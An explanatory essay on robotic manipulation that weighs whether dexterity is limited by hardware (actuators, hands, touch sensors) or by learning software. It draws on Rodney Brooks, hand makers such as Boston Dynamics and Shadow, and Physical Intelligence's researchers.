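# Actuators, hands and touch sensing: does hardware limit what AI can do in the physical world?

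## The question and the parts of a robot it concerns

Robotic manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, such as picking them up, turning them over or fitting one into another. Factory arms have done repetitive manipulation since the 1960s. A newer ambition is physical AI, meaning AI systems that act on the material world through a robot body. *Physical AI* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, states that the field has no agreed definition, and its own is broad enough to include infrastructure and scientific experiments.

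The main thing autonomous robots lack is dexterity, the ability to grasp, move and use many different objects, including unfamiliar ones, with controlled force. According to Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities and carry goods around warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling things remain in the laboratory. Roboticists broadly agree that robots lack dexterity but disagree about why, with some blaming fragile hands, weak motors and poor touch sensing, and others the software that controls the robots. They often disagree because "hardware limits dexterity" can mean several different things, and distinguishing these requires some knowledge of a robot's parts.

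### One button, from camera to cloth

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, published fifteen household challenges for humanoid robots, graded from bronze to gold. One gold task, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, was to button a man's dress shirt and hang it up. Fastening even one button uses every part of the robot relevant to this question.

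The robot first uses cameras, typically one looking down on the table and one on each wrist, to locate the button and the slit in the cloth. Then the fingertips close over the button and hide it. A person can carry on by feel, but a robot needs a tactile sensor to do so, which measures contact at the surface of a finger or palm. Each sensing point is called a taxel. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a 2026 hand from Xiaomi has 1,500 taxels. Many capable robots have no tactile sensors. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company whose robots completed eleven of Holson's fifteen tasks within months, uses no force sensing. Its software gauges force from wrist-camera footage of the rubber finger pads and the object as they deform.

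The images go to the policy, the learned program that turns sensor data into the robot's next actions. Many new policies are large neural networks that take in camera images, the current joint angles and a written instruction, and output a short sequence of target joint positions. A simpler, faster controller drives the motors towards those targets. In *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Shaoshan Liu puts the time budget at roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds for perception and 1 to 5 milliseconds for control. When a button slips, the fast controller can correct the grip almost at once, but a change of plan has to wait until the policy next runs.

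An actuator is the unit that moves a joint, usually an electric motor with gears, sensors and electronics. Designers compare actuators by torque density and power density, which are turning force and mechanical power per kilogram. Both matter a great deal in a hand because the arm has to carry the hand's weight. Small motors spin fast but produce little torque, so most actuators gear them down. The gear ratio is the number of times the motor turns for each turn of the joint. A high ratio increases torque, but it also increases reflected inertia, the motor's resistance to changes in speed as felt at the joint, which grows with the square of the ratio. If a highly geared finger reaches the button a millimetre early, it keeps pressing until the controller stops it, whereas a finger with a backdrivable joint, one that an outside force can push back through its gears, gives way.

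Quasi-direct drive pairs a large-diameter motor with a low gear ratio, which makes the joint backdrivable and lets the controller estimate force from motor current. A finger has no room for a large motor, and Pei, writing about hands, also applies the term to designs with a tiny motor and gearbox for every joint. Tendon drive moves the motors away from the joints, often into the forearm, where they pull cables that bend the fingers. This keeps the hand light, but the cables rub, stretch and go slack, which makes the relation between motor and joint harder to model.

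The end effector is the part at the end of a robot's arm that acts on objects, such as a gripper, a suction cup or a hand. The most common is the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that open and close. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dates it to the mid-1960s and says it is still the dominant form of robot hand. Shaw (2026), in *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands*, attributes this to the cost of dexterous hands and the difficulty of deploying them. A humanlike, or anthropomorphic, hand has several jointed fingers and a thumb. Engineers describe its complexity in degrees of freedom (DoF), the independent ways it can move. Each active DoF has its own motor, while total DoF also count coupled and passive joints. Sellers mix the two figures. One widely used hand in Pei's survey has 6 active and 12 total DoF because rods link some of its joints so that they bend together.

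Finally, the robot has to handle the object. A button hangs on a thread and tips when touched, the cloth around it folds, and the button fits through the slit only edge first. A person rolls the button between thumb and forefinger to get it to the right angle. A parallel-jaw gripper cannot roll anything, so the robot has to turn its whole wrist or pass the button to its other gripper. This is awkward, but it doesn't always stop the robot from doing the task. In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a robot with plain grippers reorients a key without putting it down and then uses it.

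### How policies learn

Learning from demonstration starts with teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person. The operator wears a headset or gloves, or moves a matching pair of arms, and the robot follows while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands. After some hundreds of repetitions, the engineers have a long list of observations *o*, each paired with an action *a*. They adjust the network π until its output is close to the operator's action across the whole list. In the simplest version, they minimise the average of ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖². The method is attractive because nothing in it is specific to buttons. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* has the slogan "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it". The data and computing required can be large. In Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), reaching 90% success at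 folding a random T-shirt took eight two-armed set-ups, about 131 hours of demonstrations and more than 5,000 hours of GPU time. A network that has already trained on many other tasks needs much less new data. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours for most of Holson's tasks, while a comparison model without that robot pretraining completed none of them. The pretrained model's average success rate was 52%, which is good for a demonstration but far too low for a product.

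Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of a human operator. Engineers build a simulation of the hand and the object, let the policy try out movements, and reward those that bring the object closer to its goal. Training makes the successful movements more likely, over far more attempts than a physical hand could withstand, and the engineers then load the trained policy onto the real hand. The Robot Report covered a demonstration in which Sanctuary AI, a humanoid robot company, used this method to make a 21-DoF hydraulic hand turn a cube with only its fingertips. The method's weak point is the simulation, which has to reproduce how a motor command becomes a joint movement. Friction or slack in a cable makes that hard, which is why Pei rates hands with a motor for each joint as easier to train this way. Engineers also vary friction, weight and delay at random during training,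 so that the real hand is like one more variation. Cloth bends in so many ways that a shirt is much harder to simulate than a cube.

### A human hand, a gripper and a robot hand

The human hand has 27 bones, 37 muscles and 21 degrees of freedom, according to the systematic review *The Latest Research Progress on Bionic Artificial Hands*. *Toward Cyborg*, a study of people who use motorised prostheses, puts its weight at about 400 g. Cho, Gimm and colleagues (2026) tested the strength of 48 healthy adults aged 20 to 39 in *Design and Validation of a Hand Interossei Muscle Dynamometer*. The men averaged 41 kg in a full grip and 7.3 kg in a fingertip-to-thumb pinch, and the women averaged 26 kg and 5.2 kg. Results differ a good deal between samples. In the pooled British data in *Grip Strength across the Life Course*, median grip strength for men aged 30 is 51 kg.

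The Robotiq 2F-85, a common industrial model, can serve as the example of a gripper. The figures for robot hands are makers' claims or press reports that Pei collected for several hands with 20 to 22 active degrees of freedom.

| | Human hand | Parallel-jaw gripper | 20-DoF robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | 21 DoF | 1 DoF | 20–22 active DoF |
| Mass | about 400 g, forearm excluded | about 900 g | about 600–750 g, motors included |
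| Force | 50–70 N in a fingertip pinch; 250–400 N in a full grip | 20–235 N between the jaws | 15–20 N at a fingertip |
| Price | none | a few thousand US dollars | about US$6,500–16,000 |

The comparison in the mass row favors the human hand, because most of the muscle behind a strong grip is in the forearm and pulls on tendons, whereas these robot hands carry all their motors in the palm and fingers. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a long-established research model with tendon drive, weighs about 4.3 kg including its forearm and costs more than US$100,000. The force row is more informative. A robot hand with twenty motors has roughly a third of a person's fingertip strength, and the gripper, with a single motor, can squeeze harder than either.

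### Four claims inside "hardware limits dexterity"

The ceiling claim is that no controller, however good, could do a given task with a given machine. For example, the shirt in Holson's task starts inside out, and Physical Intelligence believes that its robot cannot turn it the right way because the gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The robot also could not peel an orange with its bare gripper. It could with a metal tool, but the engineers did not count this as a success because the tool broke Holson's rules. A ceiling therefore applies to one machine and one task, and a cheap part may remove it. Ceilings that people arrive at by reasoning alone deserve more suspicion. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the key and peanut butter sandwich tasks to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras.

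Another complaint, the endurance and cost claim, is that the machine can do the task but breaks too soon or costs too much. The basic measure is cycle life, the number of grasps or movements a part survives under a stated load. Makers of leading hands quote 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand would reach its quoted cycle life in one to two months. Pei warns against treating that as a replacement interval, since the makers' test loads may not match the warehouse's.

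Another claim is that the hardware keeps robots from collecting the data that learning needs. Pei lists the slowness of teleoperating twenty joints without force feedback among the things that long held the field back. Fragile hands also limit trial and error. The designer of the Awiwi hand, built at the German aerospace centre DLR to survive a blow from a 500 g hammer, argued that such toughness would let a robot learn from its mistakes without expensive repairs. The claim is somewhat weaker now that people can record demonstrations with their own hands. In a project called DexWild, collectors wearing gloves and palm cameras worked 4.6 times as fast as teleoperators, with no robot present. But the resulting policies did worse with five parts human data to one part robot data than with two to one, so robot data still matters.

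The time claim is that better machines take longer to design and build than better software. Lead time is the time between deciding to make a part, machine or factory and having it work. In Physical Intelligence's own account, most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, while the sleeve has to wait for the next hardware revision. But hands have also improved. Pei reports that a 22-DoF hand priced at about US$6,500 arrived in 2024–2026, while the field's standard research hand costs over US$100,000. Pei also finds that hardware, data and learning methods all improved together in those years.

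Someone can accept any one of these four claims and reject the others, and much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, Epoch AI found that most handling tasks remain in the laboratory, which is equally consistent with all four claims and with the view that software is the cause.

Teleoperation makes it possible to divide the shortfall into a hardware gap and a software gap. The hardware gap is the difference between what a person can do with bare hands and what the same person can do through a robot, including whatever the remote-control link loses. The software gap is the difference between what a person can do through a robot and what the same robot can do by itself. The RAI Institute, a robotics research laboratory, reasons that if an operator can complete a task through a robot, an appropriate policy should be able to complete it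 too. An operator's failure is weaker evidence that the robot can't do the task, since the cause may be a poor headset or controls that don't convey touch.

There are four competing explanations for the shortfall. The hardware-first position is that robots will not come close to human handling until their hands are stronger, tougher and more sensitive, and that better software cannot make up for the lack of such hands. The learning-first position is that existing robots could already do far more with better control policies. Defenders of simple grippers argue that the humanlike hand is the wrong goal, because two fingers or a suction cup, with the right tools and workplace, can do most of the work that anyone will pay for. The fourth position is that hardware makes learning possible. Its main evidence is the four-legged robot, which learned to walk over rough ground after engineers gave it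 cheap motors with low gear ratios.

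## The case that hardware comes first

Some people who blame hardware think that robots cannot feel what they touch, so nobody can collect the data robots would need to learn to use their hands. Others think that motors and gears small enough for a finger are too weak, too fragile or too expensive. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer, wrote the best-known version of the argument about touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he wrote that expecting a machine to learn dexterity when nobody can measure, store or replay touch "is probably dumb. And an expensive mistake."

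Brooks was writing about humanoid robots, which their makers promise will do any manual job without changes to the tools or the workplace. The American company Figure had just announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. At Tesla, which is developing the Optimus humanoid, workers were wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Brooks thought both companies were betting that enough precise video of hands would produce dexterity. He has a stake in the question because his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

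### Brooks's premises

Brooks begins by arguing that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling with data that people had already put into a helpful form. He disputes the usual story that engineers threw out their hand-made theories and let a network work everything out from examples.

Speech engineers typically take 16,000 loudness readings a second from a microphone, boost the high frequencies that matter for consonants, cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measure the energy in a set of frequency bands for each frame. Much of this method came from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls on a wire and had to work out how much of a voice they could discard before the listener stopped understanding. By the time engineers applied machine learning to speech, they already knew that the compressed signal held enough for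 a person to follow what was said.

A camera outputs an image as a string of numbers, row by row. Software arranges these into a grid, so that neighbouring points in the scene are neighbours in the data. A convolutional network then applies the same small filters at every position, so it can recognise a cat in the corner the same way as one in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima, who described an early network of this kind in 1979, took the idea from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

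Even language models, which train on plain text, need that text converted first. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into word pieces, such as "run", "ing" and "pre", from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The model then replaces each piece with a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3. Pieces that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Writing was itself invented to carry language to readers in other places or at later times.

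Touch differs from sound, pictures and language, which people have long been able to record, send and play back to someone else. If that person understood, the recording was good enough. Nobody has an equivalent of the microphone or the loudspeaker for touch. Rich Walker, director of the British hand maker Shadow Robot, complained to Smith in *Handle with care* that vision researchers had YouTube, whereas there is no engineering science of touch that a designer could use to choose the sensors for a given object.

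The remaining premise is that human dexterity depends on touch. Brooks's evidence includes a filmed experiment in which a woman with anaesthetised fingertips took four times as long to light a match. If touch is essential and nobody can record it, video of hands leaves out part of what the robot has to learn, however much video Tesla and Figure collect.

Brooks mostly argues that hardware keeps robots from collecting the right data, and hardly any of his argument concerns motors or gears. In his history of grippers, he notes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, tough and durable enough for industry, but his argument doesn't depend on this. When a reader suggested that the computing would quickly follow once somebody built the body, he replied that sensing in the motors is not enough and that some sensing has to be in the skin that touches the object.

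Part of Brooks's argument is about training rather than hardware. Engineers usually train a policy to react to the latest sensor readings, whereas Brooks suspects that people follow a plan made up of subtasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. If he is right, a robot with perfect touch sensing could still learn the wrong thing.

Brooks's example of a better approach is a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The wearer puts one hand into a kind of glove with a robot hand fixed rigidly to it, about 10 cm away. The robot's fingers follow the wearer's, and touch sensors in them record each contact. Brooks first wrote that the device also stimulated the wearer's skin, but he later corrected this to say that the wearer feels only forces at the joints.

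### Objections and replies

The premise about engineered first stages is the easiest to attack. Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cut an image into square patches and process them without convolution. With enough training images, they match or beat convolutional networks. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, from the same year, learns speech features from the raw waveform. The 12,288 numbers GPT-3 uses to represent each token also come from training, not from a theory of language. But Brooks's argument doesn't depend much on this premise. A raw waveform is still a recording that a person can play back and understand, and a network can learn features only from a signal that somebody has captured. His argument about hands rests on the lack of such recordings for touch.

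Language models are a bigger problem for Brooks's argument. Many researchers had expected that no machine would master language without experience of the things words refer to, and Brooks admits that the models' success astonished him too. A reader drew the parallel in the comments: perhaps enough video can make up for missing touch, as enough text made up for missing senses. Brooks did not answer this. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a language model is trained on text and produces text, while a robot has to produce motor commands, and video of a hand shows little of the force behind its grip. Video does show some of that force, since soft objects dent, and this is how Physical Intelligence's robots manage without force sensors. The same reader thought the quantity of data was a bigger obstacle, since the internet has no dexterity data on the scale of its text.

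Another reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that, judging by videos, her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into the inner pocket of his bag, telling apart several objects he cannot see and pulling out the one he wants. This is a fair answer to companies that promise a replacement for any manual worker. It also makes the limitation less important, because a robot with that woman's dexterity would be far ahead of anything on sale.

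Brooks has narrowed his claim to conventional colour cameras used on their own. When a reader listed possible substitutes for touch, including infrared, ultrasound and accelerometers, he said he was not arguing against any of them. But when someone asked whether half of human speed might be enough for a machine that works around the clock, he answered that speed was not the issue and that current approaches would not learn the tasks at all.

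A later result undercuts part of that broad version. Brooks had cited Holson's household challenges to show how far robots had to go, and Physical Intelligence's robots soon completed most of them without force sensing. Touch is evidently not necessary for tasks of that difficulty, though it could still raise the robots' middling success rate considerably. The result is much weaker evidence about learning from films of human hands, because the company used demonstrations from teleoperated robots.

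A manipulation researcher who signed himself Oliver agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion but raised an objection. He was struck that the woman in the match experiment, after decades of relying on touch, needed only about twenty seconds to find a way of doing without it. His own group's robot hands keep manipulating objects under disturbance without any sensing, because their soft material gives way around the object. Brooks did not reply. If Oliver is right, softer fingers can do some of what people do by feel, which would make the shape and material of the hand more important than Brooks allows.

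### Touch sensors at Tesla and Figure

Both companies that Brooks criticized put touch sensors in their robots' hands. Tesla had shown them on the fingers of its second-generation Optimus in December 2023, well before the essay. Figure announced its Figure 03 robot, with fingertip sensors that the company designed itself, in October 2025, a few weeks after the essay. Helix 02, the control network that Figure presented in January 2026, uses the sensors' readings along with camera images.

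This answers only half of his objection. Figure's robots now have touch sensing, but the video from workers wearing camera rigs doesn't record pressure, so a policy trained on it has to learn how to use its fingertip readings from another source, such as teleoperation or simulation.

### What the hand builders say

Engineers who make robot hands tend to start with the problem of limited space. "Hands are a ruthless design trade-off," Alberto Rodriguez, director of robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 (interview excerpted in Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). He added that many current designs give up reliability and manufacturability. The magazine's own, harsher judgement was that a hand that packs everything into human dimensions will be very fragile or very expensive, probably both, and for now is good only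 for research and demonstrations. The robot may also hit a table with its hand or fall on it, which Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist* gives as a reason for not simply copying the human hand.

Much of the problem is geometric. A motor turns because magnetic forces pull along the surface of its rotor. If the pull per unit of area is σ, a rotor of radius *r* and length *L* produces a torque of 2πσ*r*²*L*, the product of σ, the surface area 2π*rL* and the lever arm *r*. At the same σ, halving every dimension cuts the torque to an eighth. But the torque a finger needs is the force at its tip times its length, so a finger half as long needs half the torque to press just as hard.

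Designers compensate for weak finger motors with gears. In Humanoid.guide's *Interview with Rob Knight*, Knight, who has designed robots and hands for two decades, says quasi-direct drive, which uses little gearing, suits a humanoid's elbows and hips, where a motor can be 120 mm or more across. A finger needs a high gear ratio, which hides light fingertip forces from the motor, so Knight adds tactile sensors to recover that information. In his account, the shortage of touch sensing is partly a result of weak motors, whereas Brooks treats it as a problem of data.

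Boston Dynamics found a different compromise for its humanoid, Atlas. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, from October 2025, quotes Rodriguez saying that the earlier gripper, which had two fingers and a thumb, could grasp almost anything. A year later the company brought out a hand with three fingers, a thumb and 13 degrees of freedom instead of seven, so that Atlas can also move an object within its grip. Pplware's *Por que motivo a nova mão do robô humanoide Atlas não tem* reports that the engineers taped their own little and ring fingers together for a day and decided that a fifth finger was not worth three more actuators. They made the joints backdrivable by using fewer, stronger motors in a hand the size of a large man's. The company reports promising early results, but no success rates, from policies that learn fast-moving tasks in simulation and then run on the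 real hand using only its joint sensors. It partly agrees with Brooks, saying that gloves and similar devices do not capture the signals needed to control a dexterous hand at high speed and that it would use such recordings only for early training.

Walker's view is closer to Brooks's. Shadow's hand can reproduce many of the movements of a human hand, but Walker says that "movement alone is not dexterity" in *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), published by ARIA, the British research agency that funds his work. Like Brooks, he gives the example of feeling for an object in a pocket, in his case a key. He measures progress by whether a robot can reliably unscrew lids from bottles of many sizes and materials. Zaki Hussein, founder of the sensor company Touchlab, which fitted its electronic skin to Shadow's hand, is less demanding about the quality of sensing. A robot with Touchlab's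 skin held on to melting ice, which he takes as a sign that detecting slip may not always require elaborate hardware or very high sampling rates. That standard falls well short of the rich human sense of touch that Brooks insists on.

Nathan Lepora's group at the University of Bristol has the most direct demonstration that touch helps. Its four-fingered hand has artificial tactile fingertips and can turn balls and toys in any direction, even upside down. The University of Bristol's *World at their fingertips* contrasts this with the hand that OpenAI trained in 2019, which needed more than 6,000 processors and a cage of 19 cameras. OpenAI's hand came from Shadow, which had sold its first to researchers in the early 2000s. The hand, or at least its forerunners, therefore existed for well over a decade before there was a learning method able to use it, which counts against the view that hardware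 always arrives last.

Asianet Newsable's *Only Starship's Harder* (2025) reports that Elon Musk called Optimus the most difficult engineering project Tesla had attempted. He has named three hard problems in building a humanoid: a hand as capable as a person's, an AI that can cope with the real world, and production in large numbers. Two of the three are hardware problems. Musk agrees with the engineers about mechanics, but Tesla trains on the kind of video that Brooks thinks is useless for the purpose.

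Hand builders rarely say that no hand can do the work. In a demonstration, the new Atlas hand holds a drill, pulls the trigger and changes the bit, though Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026) notes that a person was controlling it remotely. The mechanics can already do that job, at least for the length of a video, but the robot lacks a policy that can do it alone. The builders' stronger complaint is about endurance and cost. Knight says he can design a self-contained dexterous hand in laboratory numbers and at laboratory prices, "but we can't control it yet." He considers the mechanical problems solvable and says simulation and control lag behind.

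## The case that learning comes first

Rob Knight's complaint that he can build a dexterous hand but nobody can control it is close to the starting point of the opposing camp, which thinks existing robots could do far more with better software. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, for the biggest hardware bottleneck. Levine replied that "the AI systems of today are not pushing the hardware to the limit" and expected to have a much better answer once improved software had pushed the machines harder. His median guess for a robot that runs a household by itself was five years, which he gave only after Patel pressed him.

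Karol Hausman, another co-founder, goes further. In Sequoia Capital's January 2026 podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he says that roboticists have been "always bottlenecked on intelligence". When the interviewer asked whether hands like Tesla's had only now made it possible to dice an onion, Hausman replied that robots could have chopped vegetables with simple grippers before, if anyone had known how to control them. He accepts that a better hand raises the limit on what robots can do, but thinks they are nowhere near the limit of the hardware they already have. Both men have staked their company on this view, as Brooks has staked his on wheeled robots.

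Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of this case. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he calls robotics "primarily an ML [machine learning] algorithms problem (rather than a hardware problem)". He expects huge numbers of AI systems doing AI research to solve whatever people leave unsolved. He offers little support for the hardware half of the claim, asserting that robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved" but giving no figures for hands, motors or wear. He also allows for a few years of delay, partly from hardware lead times, while companies test robots in the physical world and build the first large batches. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* replies that even the best possible learning algorithm for today's machines would run into hard limits. It adds that researchers can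 test an automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer, while testing better robot software takes expensive trials with real robots.

### A person at the controls

As his main evidence, Hausman says that robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago, with the important caveat "if teleoperated".

If an operator can get a robot to clear a table, the RAI Institute reasons, a suitable policy could do it with the same robot. The operator adds no strength, reach or durability to the machine, only commands chosen in response to what is happening on the table. This argument shows that a good enough controller exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

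A human operator's success with a robot is clear evidence that its hardware is good enough only if the operator sees what the robot sees. An operator standing beside the robot has depth perception, a wide field of view and the sound of a plate scraping on the sink, and the robot's own cameras may supply none of that. The robot might then need better sensors as well as a better policy. The operator also has lifelong knowledge of cups and cloth, but a policy could in principle learn that.

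The argument also covers only the tasks that operators have completed, at the speeds they reached and for as long as they tried. A commenter in *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, stated it as a conditional. If a cheap algorithm could operate a robot exactly as well as a normal person could, with the same sensors, hours of practice and common sense, then building such robots would become wildly profitable and there would be billions of them within a few years.

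Meeting the condition would already require most of what AI researchers are trying to achieve, including common sense. The conclusion also depends on more than control. Others in the thread objected that affordable robots are fragile and slow, that people are still much cheaper for many jobs, and that hardware investors want a clearer payback before they start. Showing that an operator can fold sheets for an afternoon doesn't answer these objections. But one reply to the cost objection argued that perfect software would let a company use cheap machines for all sorts of work, while a company without it has to pay for better sensors, custom grippers and a tightly controlled workplace. On that account, buyers spend some of their hardware money making up for poor software.

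### Better training on chosen tasks

A stronger test than an old demonstration is to keep the task fixed, improve only the training and measure how much better the robot performs. Physical Intelligence did roughly this in late 2025 with its π*0.6 model. The tasks were folding cardboard boxes for a chocolate maker, making coffee with an industrial espresso machine and folding laundry. The engineers began with policies trained on human demonstrations and found that collecting more demonstrations of the same kind stopped helping.

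Then they let the robots practise. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The engineers trained a second network, called a value function, to estimate at each moment whether the attempt would succeed. They used changes in that estimate as the score for reinforcement learning. According to Tobi Springenberg, a Physical Intelligence researcher, throughput more than doubled, and one robot made coffee for 13 hours in a row.

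On those three jobs, the old policies got at most half the output the machine could produce. This is the best evidence the learning-first camp has, but it comes from the company itself and is weak evidence about other jobs. The company chose tasks that two flat fingers can do. Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), warns that people who watch an AI system perform one task usually overestimate its competence at related ones, because a person who could do the first could generally do the others. Holson's household challenges were a fairer sample, since an outsider wrote the list. Physical Intelligence did most of them, but blamed the gripper for its failures with the sleeve and the orange.

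Levine recognizes that a robot can perform a task well in a demonstration and still be unreliable. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he says a robot may make a perfectly reasonable peanut butter sandwich nine times out of ten and drop the tenth on the floor. It then has to clean the floor, perhaps find a mop, and deal with whatever else goes wrong. He considers handling such failures basically equivalent to the entire AI problem. He also describes a robot that washed a plate, dropped it, picked it up and put it away dirty.

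Two years earlier the company's biggest difficulty had been getting basic motor skills to work at all, and by May 2026 Levine thought it was judgement. This fits his view, since the bottleneck moved from one part of the software to another. Stronger fingers would not help a robot recognise that a dropped plate needs washing again. But he didn't say why the plate fell. If it was wet and slipped because the gripper couldn't sense it moving, a better hand would have prevented the fall and made the recovery unnecessary.

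### Correcting errors instead of avoiding them

A traditional factory arm repeats a fixed motion without visual feedback, so it has to be precise, which makes it expensive. Levine argues that a robot with cameras can use a less precise arm, because it can see where the arm ended up and adjust.

An arm's calibration hardly matters when the policy can correct its position after each move. Suppose a cheap arm's movements are each off by a tenth of the distance commanded. If the fingertip starts 50 mm from a cup handle, the first move leaves it 5 mm off. The policy uses a new camera image to command a 5 mm move, which leaves 0.5 mm. In general, with a proportional error α, the distance left after *k* moves is α*ᵏ* times the starting distance. It stops shrinking when the gap is too small for the camera to detect or the required move is smaller than the slack in the gears.

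Correction also helps with whole steps of a task. If each step of a ten-step job succeeds 95% of the time, the robot finishes the job about 60% of the time. If it can notice and repair four out of five of its mistakes, each step effectively succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the camp cares so much about recovery. Some recovery behavior appears without anyone planning it. One of the company's laundry robots picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way. It did the same every time the engineers recreated the situation.

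Learning by making and fixing mistakes depends on the mistakes being visible and reversible. Levine contrasts handling dishes with driving, where a learner can't safely do this, and he accepts that mistakes in some handling tasks are just as serious. Hidden contacts also make learning harder, because a camera can't measure a gap that the fingers cover.

Learning can correct excess force, but it can't supply force that the motor lacks. A finger that can press with at most 15 N can't match a person's 50 N pinch, however often the policy looks and tries again. Physical Intelligence's coffee robot, by contrast, pressed down on the ground coffee so hard that it nearly lifted itself off the table, and 30 to 50 episodes with human corrections taught it to be gentler.

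Learning can make up for some kinds of wear but not others. As gears loosen, a policy with visual feedback on the fingers can compensate for the growing slack, perhaps for a long time, whereas an arm replaying a fixed motion would start to miss. But the policy can't compensate for a snapped cable, and every extra attempt uses up some of the hand's cycle life. A robot that needs three tries for each grasp wears out its fingers about three times as fast. Levine seems aware of this, since the hardware questions he spends most time on are reliability and cost, and he lists a robot that doesn't break all the time among the things that really matter. He leaves open how many fingers a hand needs and thinks extreme precision is probably unnecessary.

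### Volume and price

Levine wants cheap robots mainly because they make it possible to use more robots and so collect more data. When he began working in robotics in 2014, he used a research robot called the PR2, which cost $400,000. The arms he later bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000, and Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 for each arm. He attributes the drop in price to larger production runs, better engineering and software that can work with less capable hardware.

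Starting from the first figure exaggerates the fall in price, because the PR2 was a complete robot with two arms on a wheeled base. The tenfold drop from $30,000 to $3,000 is a better comparison. Some of that drop came from accepting a less precise arm, which supports Levine's point about feedback, but that saving can't be repeated.

Brooks thinks people who expect robot prices to fall as computing prices did misunderstand why computing got cheap. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a current is flowing, so engineers could keep shrinking the current. By his count they halved it about 22 times, a roughly four-million-fold reduction, and the circuits still worked. A robot that lifts boxes can't shrink nearly as much, because it has to be strong enough to lift them. Brooks guesses that today's robots are "perhaps, just perhaps" four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually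 allow their price to fall to a quarter of what it is now.

He is right that metal parts won't follow the same path as chips. The fourfold figure is shakier because it depends on price being proportional to size. The raw metal in a small robot arm is a minor part of its $3,000 price, most of which goes on machining, assembly, electronics, engineering and profit. Higher production volume reduces those costs without making the arm smaller. Manufacturers often assume that unit cost falls by a fixed share, say 20%, with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in output (about ten doublings) cuts the cost to around 11% of its original level. That would be a larger reduction than Brooks estimates, but still negligible next to the gains in chips.

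Levine and Brooks differ more in tone than in their numbers. A quarter of $3,000 is $750, which is in the range Patel raised when he asked whether arms would cost hundreds of dollars by the end of the decade. Levine deferred to his company's head of hardware, though he said arms could be made for a small fraction of the current price. Brooks was writing about humanoids that handle the loads people handle, and he was mainly disputing the promise of robot labour at pennies an hour.

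The volume argument has a problem with order, though, because prices fall after factories make many robots, and factories make many robots after somebody finds them useful. Levine guessed that the world probably had fewer than 100,000 arms of the kind he would want to train on. Patel asked why China wouldn't win by default if the algorithms arrived and there were then too few robots, since so much of the supply chain is there. Levine didn't dispute the premise. He called for a "balanced robotics ecosystem", said that getting AI right was not the only thing that mattered, and noted that robots, unlike phones, can help to make more of themselves. So even in his version hardware may limit how many robots there are, though he denies that it currently limits what each robot can do.

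### One model for many bodies

If a single policy can drive any robot, software companies do not have to wait for the final machine. Levine told Heater he was surprised how little special treatment it took to control different robots with one model. His company's model outputs a list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot it has controlled. For a simpler robot, zeros fill the unused places. The model infers from the camera images which robot it is controlling.

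Levine's evidence that shared training helps comes from a project about a year before he co-founded the company. His group collected data from 33 other laboratories, trained one model on all of it and sent the model back to a few of them. On average its success rate was 50% better than that of the systems the laboratories had built for themselves, even though researchers tune their own systems for a long time. Levine says the tasks were academic, such as routing a cable, taking out the trash or putting things in drawers.

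They were also tasks for grippers. The project, published as *Open X-Embodiment*, described each action with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. Position and orientation mean the same thing on a long arm and a short one, so the model could learn from both. A hand with twenty finger joints needs twenty numbers where the gripper needs one. A longer list can hold those numbers, but lengthening it doesn't teach the model how to roll a button between finger and thumb.

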